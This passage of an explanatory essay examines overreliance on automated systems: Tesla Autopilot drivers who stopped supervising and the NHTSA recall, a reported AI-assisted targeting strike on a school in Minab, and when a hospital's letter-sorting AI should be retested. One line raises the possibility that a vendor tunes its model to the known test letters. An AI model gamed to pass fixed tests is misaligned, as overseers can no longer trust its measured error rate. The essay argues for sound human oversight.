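These findings are good evidence that some drivers had stopped supervising. They don't show that Autopilot caused more crashes than people driving without it, because that comparison requires knowing how many miles the cars covered and how many crashes went unrecorded. NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla was therefore loosening human control on a huge scale with incomplete data on the results.

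In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, though it didn't accept the analysis of the regulator, NHTSA. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and more checks on drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a review of whether the recall had been adequate. Updated cars had also crashed, and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

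A warning on a screen is meant to change how people behave, and a test can show whether it does. A similar prompt made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Tesla could have given the update to a few thousand drivers and measured how quickly they responded to hazards before treating it as a solution.

### The strike on a school in Minab

It is much harder to tell whether people relied on AI more than the evidence justified in the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike over 1,000 targets in a day. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, unheeded warnings, and too much reliance on AI.

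Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

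These statements can all be true. Software can work as designed and still present a target from an outdated record, and a person can make the final decision without checking the record's age. Amodei's description of the procedure concerns declared reliance, so it doesn't show how closely anyone examined this target.

The pace is only weak evidence. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, about as long as the hospital's clerk has for a letter, but many teams may have worked at once, and planners may have prepared the targets long before. Old intelligence could also have led to the same strike without any AI.

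By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. To call the strike a case of overreliance, investigators would have to establish that the system produced or endorsed the wrong target, that the people responsible acted on its output, and that a proper check would have revealed the school. None of this is publicly known. It is also not known whether the military had measured how often its staff caught planted errors when they worked at this speed. If it had not, it had too little evidence to give the system this role, whatever caused the strike.

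### When to test again

Evidence expires when a change could alter the error rate, the error acceptance rate or the chance that an accepted error does harm.

| Trigger | Example at the hospital | What the old evidence no longer supports | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less checking | Clerks used to open every letter and now open half | The error acceptance rate | Plant mistakes in the clerks' queue again |
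| New users | Temporary staff take over, or a second hospital adopts the system | The error acceptance rate | Repeat the trial with the new staff |
| New tasks | The system starts to sort children's referrals or to draft replies | The error rate, and often the harm per error | Return to full checking for the new task |
| A changed model | The vendor installs an update | The error rate and the error acceptance rate | Rerun the test letters, then plant the new model's own mistakes |
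| Removal of the fallback | The hospital drops its guarantee that nobody in the slow queue waits more than four weeks | The chance that an accepted error does harm | Recalculate the error limit and enlarge the test |

Removing the fallback is easy to overlook because the system and its users stay the same. If the four-week guarantee halved the chance of harm, dropping it halves the allowed error rate. A system that works without a clerk would then need 3,000 error-free letters instead of 1,500. A hospital that receives twice as many letters also has to halve the error rate to keep the number of harmed patients the same.

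New tasks are the easiest trigger for retesting to enforce by contract. Nolla may not use its agreement to provide any service outside its written proposal unless all parties sign an amendment, so the state will hear first if Nolla wants to prescribe tablets. Doctronic hopes to add drugs such as injectables once its system has proved safe, but a good record with tablets is only partial evidence about injections. But people can start checking a system's work less without anyone signing anything. The hospital will notice only if someone tracks the share of letters opened and the review times, and has agreed in advance how large a drop calls for a new trial.

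Renewed testing could become very expensive if a vendor updates its model every month, but the hospital can reuse much of its earlier work. It already knows the right answers for its 3,000 test letters, so it can run the new model on them overnight and count the mistakes. It should replace some of the letters each time, in case the vendor has tuned the model to them.

The clerks' trial takes the longest, so until the hospital has measured a new acceptance rate, it can assume that clerks accept every mistake and check whether the model still meets the limit. If the model doesn't, the hospital has to keep the old one or go back to full checking.

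The hospital may be unable to return to full checking if it has let its nurses go, or if they haven't sorted a letter unaided for two years. It should therefore keep enough nurses to take over, and have them regularly sort a batch of letters without seeing the system's marks. Comparing their sorting with the system's also shows how accurate the system still is.
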